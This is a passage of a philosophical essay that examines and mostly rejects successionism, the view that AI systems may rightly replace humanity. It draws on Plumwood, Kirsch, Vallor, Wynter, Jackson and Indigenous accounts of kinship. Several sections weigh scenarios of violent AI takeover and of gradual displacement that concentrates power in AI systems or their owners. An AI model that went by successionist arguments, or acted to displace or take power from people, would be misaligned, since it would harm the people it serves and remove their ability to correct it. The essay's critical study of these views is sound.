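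Negarestani's theory therefore rules out replacement by force but would permit voluntary replacement, if people found good enough reasons to withdraw in favour of machines that could reason. He doesn't say what those reasons might be, and his emphasis on commitment suggests why they would be hard to find. A woman who has promised to look after her father isn't released from the promise because a machine reasons better about duty than she does. Most commitments that people care about are to particular people, and it is difficult to see how anyone could revise them into an agreement that those people's families should end.

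Lyotard would also have objected that a machine that reasoned perfectly from the start could satisfy Negarestani's account of what it is to be human. Such a machine would never have been a child, and it would lack the slow, unfinished quality that Lyotard wanted to defend.

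## Does rejecting human superiority support accepting replacement?

Someone who reasons that humans are not superior, and that AI may therefore replace them, has left out a step:

1. Humans do not rank above other beings.
2. (missing)
3. So AI systems may replace humanity.

Two premises could link rejecting human superiority to accepting replacement. The scale premise is that beings rank on some other scale, such as intelligence or consciousness, that AI will rank above humans on it, and that higher beings may displace lower ones. The supremacy premise is that nothing is worth keeping unless it ranks above everything else.

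Hardly anyone thinks wolves are the highest form of life, but that gives a national park no reason to get rid of its wolves. If a company offered the park an engineered predator that controls deer better, and animals were ranked by hunting ability, the scale premise would let the new animal displace the wolves. Most people would first want to know what would happen to the wolves and why the park couldn't have both. The supremacy premise is even less plausible. Otters and oaks aren't supreme either, so it implies that almost nothing in the park is worth keeping.

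The LessWrong essay *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gives a similar example, an imaginary engineered forest where trees grow handholds for climbers, mushrooms glow so that walkers can find their way at night, and bears never attack. The author thinks this forest would be "pretty awesome" but wouldn't want it to replace every other forest.

The first line of the argument is also ambiguous. If it means that no being ranks above any other, it contradicts the scale premise, and together with the supremacy premise it implies that AI isn't worth keeping either. If it means only that humans are not at the top, it is compatible with the scale premise but unnecessary, because a successionist who could show that AI ranks higher, and that higher beings may displace lower ones, would reach the same conclusion without appealing to human arrogance.

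Denying human superiority removes the objection that AI must not replace humans because humans are superior. This is a serious loss for someone who had no other objection. Palladium describes the result as a crisis for humanism, which made human value and agency the foundation of philosophy. A New York Review of Books review of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) quotes him asking what reason people would have to go on existing if AI could do everything they do "but better and faster". The reviewer thinks that transhumanists who answer "none" have "a very impoverished conception of human life". The reviewer seems right. A man who plays the piano badly for his children has no reason to stop playing when he hears that a computer plays better, and even less reason to stop living.

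Most successionists rely on the scale premise but use different scales. Moravec ranks minds by how far they see, Faggella by consciousness and capability, and Verdon by usefulness to a growing civilisation. Sutton's remark that there is nothing sacred about human DNA is closer to the supremacy premise, because he treats the lack of sacred status as settling whether people should survive. Hayles, Haraway, Braidotti and Herbrechter accept neither premise. Neither do Land, who recognises no standard outside capital, and MacCormack, who wants humans to die out because of the harm they do. Among the critics of humanism, Colebrook comes closest to the supremacy premise. She doubts that human life keeps its value once nobody may appeal to human intelligence, but her doubt applies to machines too.

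### Plumwood on dualism

In 1985 a crocodile seized the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood as she tried to get from her canoe to a riverbank, and rolled her under the water three times. She escaped with terrible injuries, and then argued against the park rangers' plan to go back and shoot a crocodile. The attack gave her cause to think about whether humans rank above other animals. She came to think that people are food for other animals, just as other animals are food for people, even though she had fought as hard as she could to avoid being eaten.

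In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), Plumwood examines how people come to believe in such rankings. She objects to dualism, a way of drawing a distinction that makes one side seem both inferior and alien, but not to distinctions between humans and nature or between men and women. She argues that a dualism arises when a dominant group depends on a subordinate one and denies that dependence.

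She identifies five features of dualism, and a cattle station in colonial Australia can illustrate them. The owner relies on Aboriginal stockmen but leaves them out when he says he built the place himself. He exaggerates every difference between himself and them and ignores the similarities (radical exclusion, or hyperseparation). He describes them by what they lack compared with him, such as fences, writing and a church (incorporation). He values them only for their work, as though they had no purposes of their own (instrumentalism). He calls them all "natives", although they may belong to several peoples who speak different languages (homogenisation).

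Plumwood died in 2008 and did not write about AI successors, so applying her list to them goes beyond anything she claimed. In the speech that Vox reports, Faggella contrasted "23 chromosomes" with "the cosmic questions". This is radical exclusion, because it treats human biology and cosmic questions as opposites, although everyone who has ever asked such questions had chromosomes. It also homogenises, because it reduces eight billion people to one genetic formula. His image of humanity as a torch is instrumentalist, since a torch exists for the sake of its flame. The image also involves incorporation, since it values people only for their share of something a machine might have more of. Backgrounding fits less well, because Faggella credits humanity with carrying the flame this far, though he leaves out the miners, electricians and writers on whom AI systems depend.

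These matches don't refute Faggella, because a farmer thinks about his tractor in most of these ways without wronging it. Plumwood's list is a useful warning when the side someone looks down on has a life of its own, as people do. But the list doesn't prove that the two sides of a dualism have equal claims, which needs a separate argument.

Plumwood is just as critical of people who reverse a hierarchy. Western writers had long said that women were closer to nature than men and therefore inferior. Some feminists agreed that women were closer to nature but argued that this made them better. Plumwood finds three assumptions in the old view: that women belong to nature, that nature is inferior to reason, and that nature and reason are opposites. Feminists who only want to admit women to the world of reason reject the first assumption and keep the others. Feminists who reverse the ranking reject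 the idea that nature is inferior but still treat nature and reason as opposites. They may also end up praising traits that women developed because they had so little power. Plumwood would reject the opposition itself and treat both men and women as part of nature and culture.

Her analysis also helps explain the argument over humanity's future. Traditional humanists treated reason and nature as opposites, ranked reason above nature and put humans on the side of reason. Moravec also treats the two as opposites and ranks reason higher, but he expects reason to move from people to machines. Someone who calls humanity a virus on the Earth ranks nature above reason, but still treats people as intruders in nature.

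Patricia Jagentowicz Mills, one of Plumwood's critics, worried that women who stopped regarding nature as inferior would have to accept whatever it did to them, and so give up the right to abortion. Plumwood answered that people don't have to choose between treating nature as a slave and treating it as a master. They can stop despising nature and still resist it when it threatens them. Someone who stops believing in human supremacy can give the same answer to a successionist who tells her to accept AI as the next stage of evolution.

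### Kirsch's convergence

Kirsch thinks that humanity's harshest critics and the people who want to improve it both accept its disappearance. In his book and in *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, an essay drawn from it, he calls the critics "Anthropocene anti-humanists". These critics think people have damaged the Earth so badly that our species deserves to disappear. The improvers are transhumanists, who in his account want to create intelligent beings that will no longer be *Homo sapiens*. He writes that the futures the two groups imagine are opposites in most ways but share one fundamental feature: "They are worlds from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so."

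Kirsch explains well why someone might see things this way. People used to fear that humanity would destroy itself through its vices, as in a nuclear war. Now they learn that it may do so by pursuing things almost everyone considers good, such as comfort and large families. If each new child takes something irreplaceable from other species, human flourishing is no longer simply good. Kirsch also thinks both movements attract people who trust science but want an absolute moral cause. Both ask for a sacrifice in which, in his words, "we give our life meaning by giving it up."

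The two views converge only in their conclusion, though, and their reasons conflict, as Kirsch points out. Antihumanists think the universe can be meaningful without any consciousness in it, whereas transhumanists think it would be meaningless without minds, which needn't be human. Some transhumanists dream of turning all the matter they can reach into "computronium", material arranged to process information, which for someone who wants the forests back would be worse than anything people have done so far.

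A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Kirsch counts too many people as antihumanists. Kirsch includes Jane Bennett, along with Graham Harman and Timothy Morton, two philosophers who deny that humans are subjects in a world of mere objects. The reviewer says they want to dismantle the conceptual barriers around humanity and have nothing against human existence. If that makes them antihuman, he argues, Buddhists are antihuman too, because they deny that anyone has an unchanging self. Kirsch also cites Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory*, in which some activists think trees are superior to people, as a sign that readers are embracing antihumanist ideas, but readers can enjoy a novel without agreeing with its characters.

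Many of Kirsch's transhumanists don't fit his claim either, since they want to live for a very long time. The claim best fits a few people on each side who welcome a world without humans. It doesn't show that denying human superiority leads to that view, because those people instead cite environmental harm or the value of greater minds.

### If nothing ranks higher, what is wrong with replacement?

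The New Atlantis argues that Kirsch's humanism gives him "very little purchase" against the people he describes, and that he surrenders to them in the end. Critical posthumanists have a similar problem, because if nothing ranks above anything else, they need to explain why replacing people with machines would be worse than replacing horses with tractors.

One answer, which Samuel gives in Vox, is that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from "some cosmic vantage point". She writes that "we're valuable to us." A mother can pull her son out of a river without claiming that he outranks other children. Relationships like hers are a strong reason to resist a violent takeover, since everyone the machines killed would be somebody's child or friend.

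Existing relationships are a weaker reason against gradual displacement, because a woman who loses her job to an AI model is still her daughter's mother. But people also form ties by needing one another, as a pupil needs a teacher, and many of those ties would fade if machines met every need. If humans were replaced through voluntary childlessness, existing relationships could run their full course, and nobody has a relationship with a person who will never exist.

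People might still find it harder to live well without a next generation. Kirsch's essay describes the film *Children of Men*, in which women stop having babies in 2009 and society is falling apart by 2027. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, such as seeking a cure for cancer, would lose its point if nobody were to live after them. But the people in the film had no choice, and a generation that chose to be the last might cope better.

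Suffering matters whoever feels it, so the suffering that replacement would cause is a reason against it even if humans aren't superior to other beings. This reason counts against nearly every violent takeover. But it would also be terrible if a machine killed everyone painlessly in their sleep, so suffering can't be all that is wrong with killing. Gradual displacement might cause a great deal of suffering or very little, depending on how well the displaced people live.

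Suffering is a reason for voluntary childlessness rather than against it, because people who are never born never suffer. The South African philosopher David Benatar considers this reason decisive. He argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, and that people overlook how much of life is unpleasant. For example, they are seldom neither too hot nor too cold. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books replies that a person who is cold can put on a sweater. But Benatar's argument doesn't support Faggella's position, because it covers every being that can feel and so implies that creating a conscious AI would also be wrong if it suffered even slightly.

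Consent becomes more important when people stop believing in ranks, because nobody can then claim a higher rank as a reason to ignore others' wishes. A violent takeover ignores consent entirely. Gradual displacement is harder to judge, because people may agree to every step without agreeing to the result. Similarly, a man who takes out forty small loans agrees to each one but not to going bankrupt. His creditors might fairly say that he could have added them up, whereas no single customer or voter could stop displacement by refusing one step. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody could complain about a lack of consent, but any couple who wanted a baby would still be entitled to have one. The need for consent would also protect an AI that had a will of its own and counted as an equal. People would need its agreement, or a very good reason, before they replaced it with a newer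 model.

The best objection to gradual displacement is that it could concentrate power. Even if people sold their businesses willingly, nobody suffered, and each government department had good reasons to buy the software, a few owners or the AI systems themselves could end up controlling everything that people need. Nobody could then remove them if they behaved badly. Vox reports that several of successionism's wealthy supporters want to escape the control of democratic governments, in space colonies or in "network states" that companies would build. A violent takeover would concentrate power even more quickly. Voluntary childlessness need not concentrate it, but there would be reason for suspicion if the companies that stood to inherit the world also set young couples' wages and rents.

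None of this shows that anyone would be wronged if everyone freely chose to have no children, but that could still be a loss. Manx, for example, lost its last native speaker, Ned Maddrell, in 1974. Manx isn't superior to English, and nobody on the Isle of Man needed it for daily life, but some people there thought it was worth keeping, and children now learn it at school. Humanity could likewise be worth continuing for those who care about it, without any claim to superiority. That is a good reason to have children and to hope that others will, but it doesn't make it wrong to have none.

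### The new humanists and the pope

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects an inference almost identical to the one above. In the Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she says transhumanism is becoming more popular because people are tired, lonely and unsure of the future, and find it hard to have faith in one another. She thinks the resulting contempt for humanity is a symptom of social malaise that some people present as enlightenment. She grants that humanists were wrong to imagine that other living things had no feelings or moral standing. After correcting that mistake, she says, it is easy to go "one step further" and decide that humans don't need to be part of the story.

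Vallor thinks humanists went wrong by failing to see that people depend on a much larger living system and that human value is "inseparable and intertwined with the value of other living things", not by thinking humans important. Plumwood makes a similar point about denied dependence. Vallor's view explains how someone can stop treating animals as tools without thinking any less of people. But dependence doesn't create value, since a tapeworm also depends on its host. And people need forests more than forests need people, so a successionist could agree that everything is intertwined and still ask what would be missing if humans were gone. Vallor also needs to claim that human lives are good for those who live them.

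She does want a new humanism. Like Braidotti, she finds the old ideal of the rational individual "heavily gendered and racialized", and says it ignored the networks of care that hold communities together. She also rejects the idea that human beings have a blueprint that technology might spoil. She takes the term "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. People have to decide each morning whether to live differently from the day before or keep their existing commitments, and as far as she knows no other creature does.

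When Samuel asks for a positive vision of the future, Vallor replies that for a threatened being "survival is a positive future". She thinks the demand for something grander can distract people from repairing what they depend on now. She doesn't object to sharing the planet with many new kinds of minds, including artificial ones if anyone can make them. She resents companies selling products "disguised as minds", and she says that Anthropic's Claude is a language model built to play the role of a mind. A reader can disagree with her about Claude and still accept her main point, that welcoming new minds doesn't require existing ones to disappear.

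Samuel contrasts this with a humanism that finds value only in humans as they are now. Her example is Pope Leo XIV, whose letter is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence", according to the Vatican press notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Vox quotes a sentence in which he says that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this approach to mean using technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species. She finds it inadequate because humans have never stopped changing. Farming, for example, altered the shape of their jaws.

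Her criticism applies to a ban on enhancement, but dignity is also an answer to replacement, and there the pope's position is stronger than she allows. Catholics traditionally base dignity on the belief that God made human beings in his image. This is a form of human exceptionalism, but it doesn't depend on superior ability, since a newborn baby has as much dignity as a professor. Humans would therefore keep their dignity even if an AI surpassed everyone at everything. People who don't share the pope's faith need another basis for dignity, but they can still accept that a person's claim to live doesn't depend on how well she performs.

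### Herbrechter's reply and his admission

Herbrechter distrusts calls for a new humanism. He considers the promise to rebalance technology and humanity "precisely the kind of ideology that has allowed technoscientific capitalism to reign supreme", and he compares the wish to put humans back at the centre to a campaign to "make the human great again". He points out that scientists sincerely believe they work for the benefit of humanity, while investors and armies decide what becomes of their discoveries. OpenAI's official mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", illustrates his concern, because a company could say the same about almost any product.

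This is a good objection to humanism as a slogan but a weak one to Vallor, who criticises the same companies as he does and also rejects the idea of the self-sufficient individual. She could also accept the responsibility for other living things that he asks humans to take on. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether the word "humanism" is worth keeping.

Critical posthumanists used the idea of "originary technology", that people have always made themselves with tools, to challenge the belief in human autonomy. Herbrechter now concedes that this was "a bit of an own goal", because transhumanists make the same claim and conclude that a species that has always been technological has no reason to resist becoming more so. He thinks this makes it "virtually impossible" for posthumanists to separate themselves clearly from transhumanism. He adds that entanglement with technology can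 make the transhumanist course look more and more inevitable.

The same argument can be made against Vallor and Samuel. Vallor says that people have been changing themselves with language and tools since they "climbed down from the trees". Samuel goes further and says that everyone is already transhuman in some sense. Her examples include eyeglasses and antidepressants.

But the transhumanist conclusion also needs the premise that people should accept any change that continues a long series of earlier ones. People have always eaten, and they still refuse spoiled food. Herbrechter proposes replacing originary technology with "originary mediality", the idea that humans became human mainly by finding themselves in the middle of a world and mediating between it and themselves, as other animals probably do too. This changes the account of human origins but doesn't show which technologies people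 should refuse. His practical advice is more useful. He says that there are only particular technologies, not technology in general, and that people should examine how each one mediates between them and the world. For example, a hearing aid helps a deaf woman talk to her grandchildren, while a program that calls her every Sunday in their voices, so that they don't have to, takes their place. She can keep the hearing aid and refuse the program, even though both belong to the long history of people using tools.

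Herbrechter also suspects that theorists have helped to create what they criticise. In the 1980s and 1990s they celebrated the breaking of boundaries and the mixing of identities, while companies turned both into products and lifestyles. He writes that philosophical posthumanists often fail to see their own part in promoting technoscientific capitalism, to which they continue to "give ideas". He may be right, but he doesn't name an engineer or a company that took an idea from a posthumanist book, and the two groups could have arrived at similar ideas separately. Page's use of the word "speciesism" shows that he knew the word, but not that he took his ideas from posthumanists.

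A little French philosophy reached effective accelerationism through Land, whom Verdon's notes credit. The idea that reached it was that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, which is different from Haraway's or Braidotti's criticism of human supremacy. Transhumanists prefer to name an older source. As The New York Review of Books notes, Max More, often called a founder of the movement, traces transhumanism to the Renaissance humanist Pico della Mirandola, whose *Oration on the Dignity of Man* has God tell his highest creation that it may fashion itself in whatever shape it prefers.

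## Who counts as human, and whether AI counts as kin

In Pico's oration, God tells Adam that he may sink to the level of the brutes or rise to the level of the divine. The Jamaican novelist and theorist Sylvia Wynter quotes this speech at the start of *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), which is about the people whom Europeans went on to treat as brutes. Wynter wants to keep the idea of humanity, but she objects that one group of humans has passed itself off as all of them. If she is right, anyone who proposes to replace humanity, or to move beyond it, first has to explain whom they mean by "humanity".

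### Wynter on "Man"

Wynter uses "Man" for the Western middle-class idea of a human being, which she says "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". A hospital would make the same kind of mistake if it tested its drugs only on men and then published the results as the normal human dose. Women who reacted differently would seem abnormal because nobody had studied them.

In Wynter's history, medieval Europeans thought of a proper human being as a Christian, which excluded heretics, infidels and pagans. The Church taught that ordinary people were sinful by nature, which justified the authority of celibate priests over them. Renaissance humanists replaced the Christian with a rational subject of the state, whom Wynter calls Man1. She credits this change with freeing lay people from the clergy and helping to make modern physics possible. But Europeans also began to sort people by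 their capacity to reason, and they decided that the peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans had too little of it. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who defended the Spanish settlers against the missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas, thought Spaniards differed from Indians almost as much as men differ from monkeys.

Man2 is Wynter's term for the human understood as a biological organism, a conception that dates from about the end of the eighteenth century. Europeans now described colonised peoples as less evolved and put Black Africans at the bottom. Wynter describes someone in that position as "dysselected by Evolution until proven otherwise".

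Wynter uses Greek astronomy to explain why people rarely notice that they have made up such a standard. The Greeks believed that the heavens were perfect and the Earth was not. She thinks they had projected their own ranking of citizens above slaves onto the sky, where it looked like a fact of nature. Other societies have said that gods or ancestors laid down their social order, and she thinks modern people attribute theirs to evolution.

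Wynter tries to explain too much with her theory. She treats racism, poverty and climate change as parts of a single struggle between Man and the rest of humanity, but Soviet planners, who claimed to have abolished the middle class, ruined the Aral Sea by diverting its rivers. Las Casas defended the Indians by appealing to the older Christian view, so a picture of the human can give people a reason to protect even those it excludes. Wynter's central claim survives these objections because it requires only that powerful people took their own kind as the standard for everyone, and there is plenty of evidence that they did.

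### Who decides for humanity?

Wynter wrote about colonialism, so applying her argument to AI successors is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Larry Page calls digital life the next step in cosmic evolution, and the e/acc notes appeal to the will of the universe. Both present a choice that particular people are making as the work of evolution, much as a colonial governor could say that nature had decided which peoples would survive.

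Many successionists rank beings by intelligence, which is close to the scale Sepúlveda used. They can reply that this ranking favours no race, because AI will surpass everyone, Spaniards and Indians alike. But a rule that more intelligent beings may displace less intelligent ones also applies when both are human, so a successionist who doesn't want to justify conquest has to add an exception. The obvious way is to say that a person's claim to live doesn't depend on her intelligence, and that gives her the same protection against a machine.

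Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, a scholar of literature and race, directed a similar challenge at posthumanists in "Outer Worlds" (2015), an essay on the persistence of race in movements "beyond the human". She mainly asks what conception of the human these writers are moving beyond, "and crucially whose", a question that Critical Posthumanism's *Whose Posthumanism?* quotes. A professor whose humanity nobody has doubted can give up the privileges of Man, but a man whose doctors take his pain less seriously because he is Black may still need to insist that he is as human as their other patients.

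In *Becoming Human* (2020), Jackson argues that slaveholders often recognised the humanity of the people they enslaved and exploited it. In her words, "slavery is a technology for producing a kind of human". American courts, for example, treated an enslaved woman as property when her owner sold her, but as a person responsible for her actions when they tried her for a crime. Jackson therefore rejects the view that everyone should be included in the category of Man before it is abolished.

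Jackson objects that theorists have overlooked people who were already living and thinking outside the European model. Jackson (2013) begins an earlier essay with a line by the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire about a "humanism made to the measure of the world". Césaire published it in 1950, sixteen years before Foucault compared man to a face drawn in sand, so a history of antihumanism that starts with Foucault starts too late. In "Outer Worlds", Jackson complains that scholars trying to move beyond the human have ignored what Black people have made of being human. Critical Posthumanism's *Animality and Blackness* connects her work with Wynter's later remark that "being human is a praxis", something people do and can therefore do differently.

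This counts against posthumanists who say that "we" have ruined the planet and must learn humility. Wynter cites figures from around 2000, according to which the richest fifth of the world's people caused three quarters of its pollution. Rosi Braidotti and Stefan Herbrechter have conceded that "we" are not equally to blame. But Braidotti also suggests that people whom humanists excluded may already be posthuman, and calling them posthuman gives them no new rights.

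Jackson's essays are about race, animals and slavery, and "Outer Worlds" doesn't discuss AI succession. Still, her question is harder for successionists to answer than for posthumanists. Posthumanists who have the wrong people in mind can correct their theory later, but if successionists speak for humanity without asking everyone else, there may be nobody left to correct them.

### Three accounts of kinship with machines

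In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite write directly about AI, from the perspective of people whose ancestors scientists and preachers "declared non-human". They were replying to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted technology to serve human flourishing. They objected that Ito still put humans at the centre, and proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that includes robot dogs and AI. Like Haraway, they look for kin beyond their own species, but draw on much older Indigenous traditions. They stress that there is no single Indigenous philosophy and that none of them speaks for a whole people.

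Arista, who is Hawaiian, tells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose parents buried him. The first taro plant grew from his body, and his younger brother, also named Hāloa, looked after it. Taro has fed Hawaiians ever since, and they still avoid arguing at meals when poi, which is made from pounded taro, is on the table. Arista suggests treating AI as people should treat the land, which feeds those who care for it. She judges a relationship by *pono*, a balance that has to be good for everyone in it. She thinks people now imagine AI as a slave that adds to its developers' wealth and *mana* (power or prestige), which upsets the balance between people as well as between people and machines.

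Plains Cree divides things into animate and inanimate, and Pechawis explains that neither is better. A record player is animate but a radio isn't, and some toys become animate while a child is playing with them. Animate and inanimate things all belong to the circle of kinship, *wahkohtowin*. When Pechawis proposed at a dinner party in 2018 that AI might belong too, most of his guests, Native people from several nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently. Keith Goulet, an expert on Cree language and tradition, explained which words he would use for an AI that was a younger sibling or an older sister. He would accept an AI as kin, provided he could treat it differently from human kin, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

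Pechawis fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" with the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. He isn't worried that a rogue AI will destroy humanity. One remedy would be for Indigenous people to develop AI themselves, but he points out that they make up only about five per cent of the population in Canada and two per cent in the United States. He also imagines inviting self-aware machines to learn Indigenous languages, and perhaps to attend ceremonies.

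Kite describes a Lakota ceremony for making relatives, the *huŋká*. An early ethnographer wrote that anyone who wanted to take part should first consider whether he could afford the feasts, because he was expected to give away everything he owned. Kite also says that in Lakota thought humans can't create spirits, so an engineer who builds a machine has not given it one, though it may already have one. Her grandfather regards stones as ancestors who speak and want to help. Computers come from mined stone, so anyone who enters a relationship with AI also enters one with the mines.

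Kite goes too far when she writes that no being is safe from slavery if people can enslave "even a single object", since most people use hammers without wanting to own anyone. Her point about mines is better. A firm that spoke politely to its chatbot but poisoned a village to get the metal for it would have badly misunderstood kinship, which would also include obligations to the villagers.

In all three accounts, kinship places duties on both sides. The taro feeds the people who tend it, and a new relative gives as well as receives. Richard Sutton agrees with Lewis and colleagues that it would be wrong to keep powerful machines as slaves, but he talks as though the alternative were to let them take charge. Lewis and colleagues instead propose a relationship in which each side can fail in its duties to the other, so an AI that took the water a town lived on would be a bad relative, however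 clever it was.

### Does a machine have a point of view?

In *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously* (2020), Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher at the University of Twente, argues that designers who call smart products companions have misunderstood them. Van Dijk asks readers to imagine a household robot whose software outputs 1 when its camera shows a person and 2 when it shows a cat. The robot's engineers chose the two categories, decided what its sensors would pick up and trained it until its answers matched theirs, so it only seems to have learned the difference by itself. The robot turns the world into numbers, makes a judgment about them and then moves. Van Dijk thinks this copies René Descartes's picture of a mind that stands apart from the world and tries to control it, a picture posthumanists reject.

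He argues that a living body works differently. A cat's eyes and muscles evolved together as it moved around and kept itself alive, and nobody told it beforehand what anything meant. He calls this embodied sense-making. Machines can extend human sense-making, as a stick extends a blind man's reach, but in his view they do none of their own. He thinks a robot vacuum cleaner is more like a spy's hidden camera than a member of the household, because it gathers data for the company that sold it.

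His example fits a simple classifier better than a language model, whose builders don't give it a short list of categories to learn. The model still gets its categories from people, but so does a child who learns the word "cat" from her father. The stronger part of van Dijk's argument is that a living thing has a stake in perceiving the world correctly. A cat gets hurt if it misjudges a jump, but software loses nothing by mistaking the cat for a person. Katherine Hayles, who thinks language models do make meaning of a kind, would disagree, and no obvious experiment would settle the question.

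If van Dijk is right, AI succession would leave a crude copy of the humanist mind without living people, rather than take the world beyond humanism. His argument also counts against Pechawis, who assumes for the sake of discussion that machines will be conscious. It counts much less against Kite, since a stone can be her relative without being able to make sense of the world. Because that kind of kinship includes stones, it gives AI no special claim to power.

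Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that nobody can verify consciousness in an AI system, so a rule that requires proof will ignore relationships that already matter. They don't claim that any current system is conscious. Italian regulators banned the companion app Replika in 2023 after users reported dependence and grief, and researchers later found that sudden changes to the companions' personalities had damaged users' mental health. Pasandi and Pasandi want to assess how AI products affect the people attached to them, recognize degrees of moral standing for AI systems rather than a yes or no, and take the machines' environmental impact into account.

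Their cases support the assessments better than they support moral standing for AI. A parent shouldn't throw away a child's favourite teddy bear, but she owes that to the child. The grief of Replika's users likewise shows that the company owed something to them. Basing an AI's standing on relationships is also dangerous, because companies can manufacture them. Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment with 1,163 people, who gave more moral consideration to AI systems that had bodies, helped others, made their own decisions and expressed emotion. A company could build all four features into a product to win it protection, while a conscious system that worked alone in a warehouse might get none because nobody was fond of it.

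In *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans*, Stefan Herbrechter (2024) draws on the philosopher Richard Rorty's idea that people learn to care about strangers less through arguments than through a "sentimental education", for example by reading novels. Herbrechter wants this education to reach beyond the human species, and perhaps eventually to some technical objects. But he won't rank such objects above the rest of biodiversity, so a company could not justify draining a marsh for a data centre by pointing out that its AI was more intelligent than the frogs. Whether the marsh should be drained would remain open, and the decision would have to take the marsh itself into account.

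### Why kin need not be heirs

Someone who accepts an AI as kin may have to stop treating it as a mere tool, but she hasn't agreed to make way for it, just as adopting a son doesn't mean agreeing to move out of the house. Kin have duties to one another while they are alive, which is different from an heir taking over what someone leaves behind.

A successionist could answer that kin usually inherit, and that this is why Hans Moravec called his machines "mind children". But children inherit when their parents die, and expecting to inherit gives them no right to hasten those deaths. In 1882 a New York teenager called Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property in his will. Seven years later the state's highest court ruled that Palmer could not inherit it. If AI took over violently, it would be in the same position as Palmer, and kinship would not entitle it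 to inherit.

If AI gradually displaced people, they would still be alive and would still own what the AI systems managed for them. A daughter who manages her elderly father's money has to spend it on him, even if she is better with money than he ever was. AI systems that ran the economy for people would likewise have a duty to use it for those people.

Humanity's voluntary withdrawal is the hardest case, because somebody or something would be left with the Earth. AI kin might have a claim to it, but so would all our other kin. In *AI as a Child of Mother Earth*, Xu and Ge (2024) imagine a robot called Fir who makes tea in the morning and pours a cup onto the garden soil for the Earth. She names a Pacific island as her home town and feels an affinity with fir trees. Unlike Moravec's machine, which is an only child, Fir has siblings of every species, so she couldn't expect to inherit everything.

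Fir is also a birthday present and comes with a product manual. Xu and Ge don't treat this as a problem, although nobody can buy a sister. If Fir really is kin, her owner presumably should not be able to sell her, and her manufacturer should not be able to switch her off when it releases a new model. People who call a machine family but still treat it as property want the affection without taking on the obligations that family members have to each other.

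The inference from kinship to succession also confuses two meanings of kinship. Inheritance usually follows descent, but Haraway's idea of kin has little to do with descent, and Klumbytė's *Algorithmic Kinning* extends that idea to intelligent machines. Lewis and colleagues don't discuss AI succession as such, but they end by stating that "we flourish only when all of our kin flourish", and those kin include human beings.

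### What plurality would require

Wynter and Jackson object to one group speaking for humanity, and under Arista's idea of balance, many parties are better than one. Together, these views suggest a future with many peoples, species and kinds of machine, in which none decides for all the others. That future is attractive but would be demanding in practice.

A plural world would have to let people refuse AI. Pechawis's dinner guests didn't want AI in their circle of kinship, and a philosopher's view that relationships are good wouldn't justify forcing it on them. They would need schools, clinics and courts that worked without AI. A plural world would also need AI systems that really differed from one another. Pechawis expects machines to take on the values of the people who build them, so a hundred models from three companies, trained on much the same text, would add less variety than one might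 expect from so many.

Animals and rivers can't represent themselves, and the people who represent them may pursue their own interests instead. New Zealand has one of the better arrangements. Since 2017 the Whanganui River has been a legal person with two human representatives. The government nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. Neither representative can decide alone what is in the river's interest. If an AI system ever deserved a representative, the company that sold it should not choose that person.

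Voting would be harder still. A firm can copy an AI system a million times in an afternoon, so if every copy had a vote, the firm could win any election. People could accept AI systems as kin and still refuse to give every copy a vote. That needn't be an insult, since Goulet could care for the giraffe and the grandchild without treating them alike. A majority of people and machines might properly decide where to build a reservoir, but some decisions would have to be beyond any vote, such as ending one of the peoples or species in the arrangement.

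## Will humans and AI systems go on needing each other?

A world shared by many peoples, species and kinds of machine would be more secure if none of them could manage without the others. But either humans or technologies may eventually be able to do without the other, even if they have always shaped each other. This entanglement makes it hard to see how one could simply take the other's place, though a close relationship can still harm one side.

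### What symbiosis includes

Biologists use "symbiosis" for species that live in close contact. When asked for an example on The Good Robot, N. Katherine Hayles described the cattle egret, a bird that perches on a cow and eats the insects on its back. This feeds the bird and gives the cow some relief. But the term also covers parasites, so a tick sucking the cow's blood is its symbiont too. A relationship can also change from one type to the other. Bacteria that live harmlessly on a person's skin may cause a dangerous infection if they get into a wound.

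Sometimes one partner absorbs the other. Hayles takes her main example from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy from food. Larger cells swallowed some of these bacteria without fully digesting them, and the two eventually merged. The extra energy made plants and animals possible.

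The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion now makes only 13 of its thousand or more proteins and gets the rest from the cell around it. It can't live outside the cell, and the cell breaks it down if it stops working properly. AI succession could leave human beings in a similar position, living inside a system that feeds them and makes all the important decisions.

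Even the partnership between cells and mitochondria can end. In 2016 biologists reported that a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut had no mitochondria at all, although its ancestors had them for more than a billion years. It lives where there is little oxygen, so it gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors had also picked up bacterial genes that let them make a component many proteins need, which was the mitochondria's other essential job.

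### Hayles's technosymbiosis

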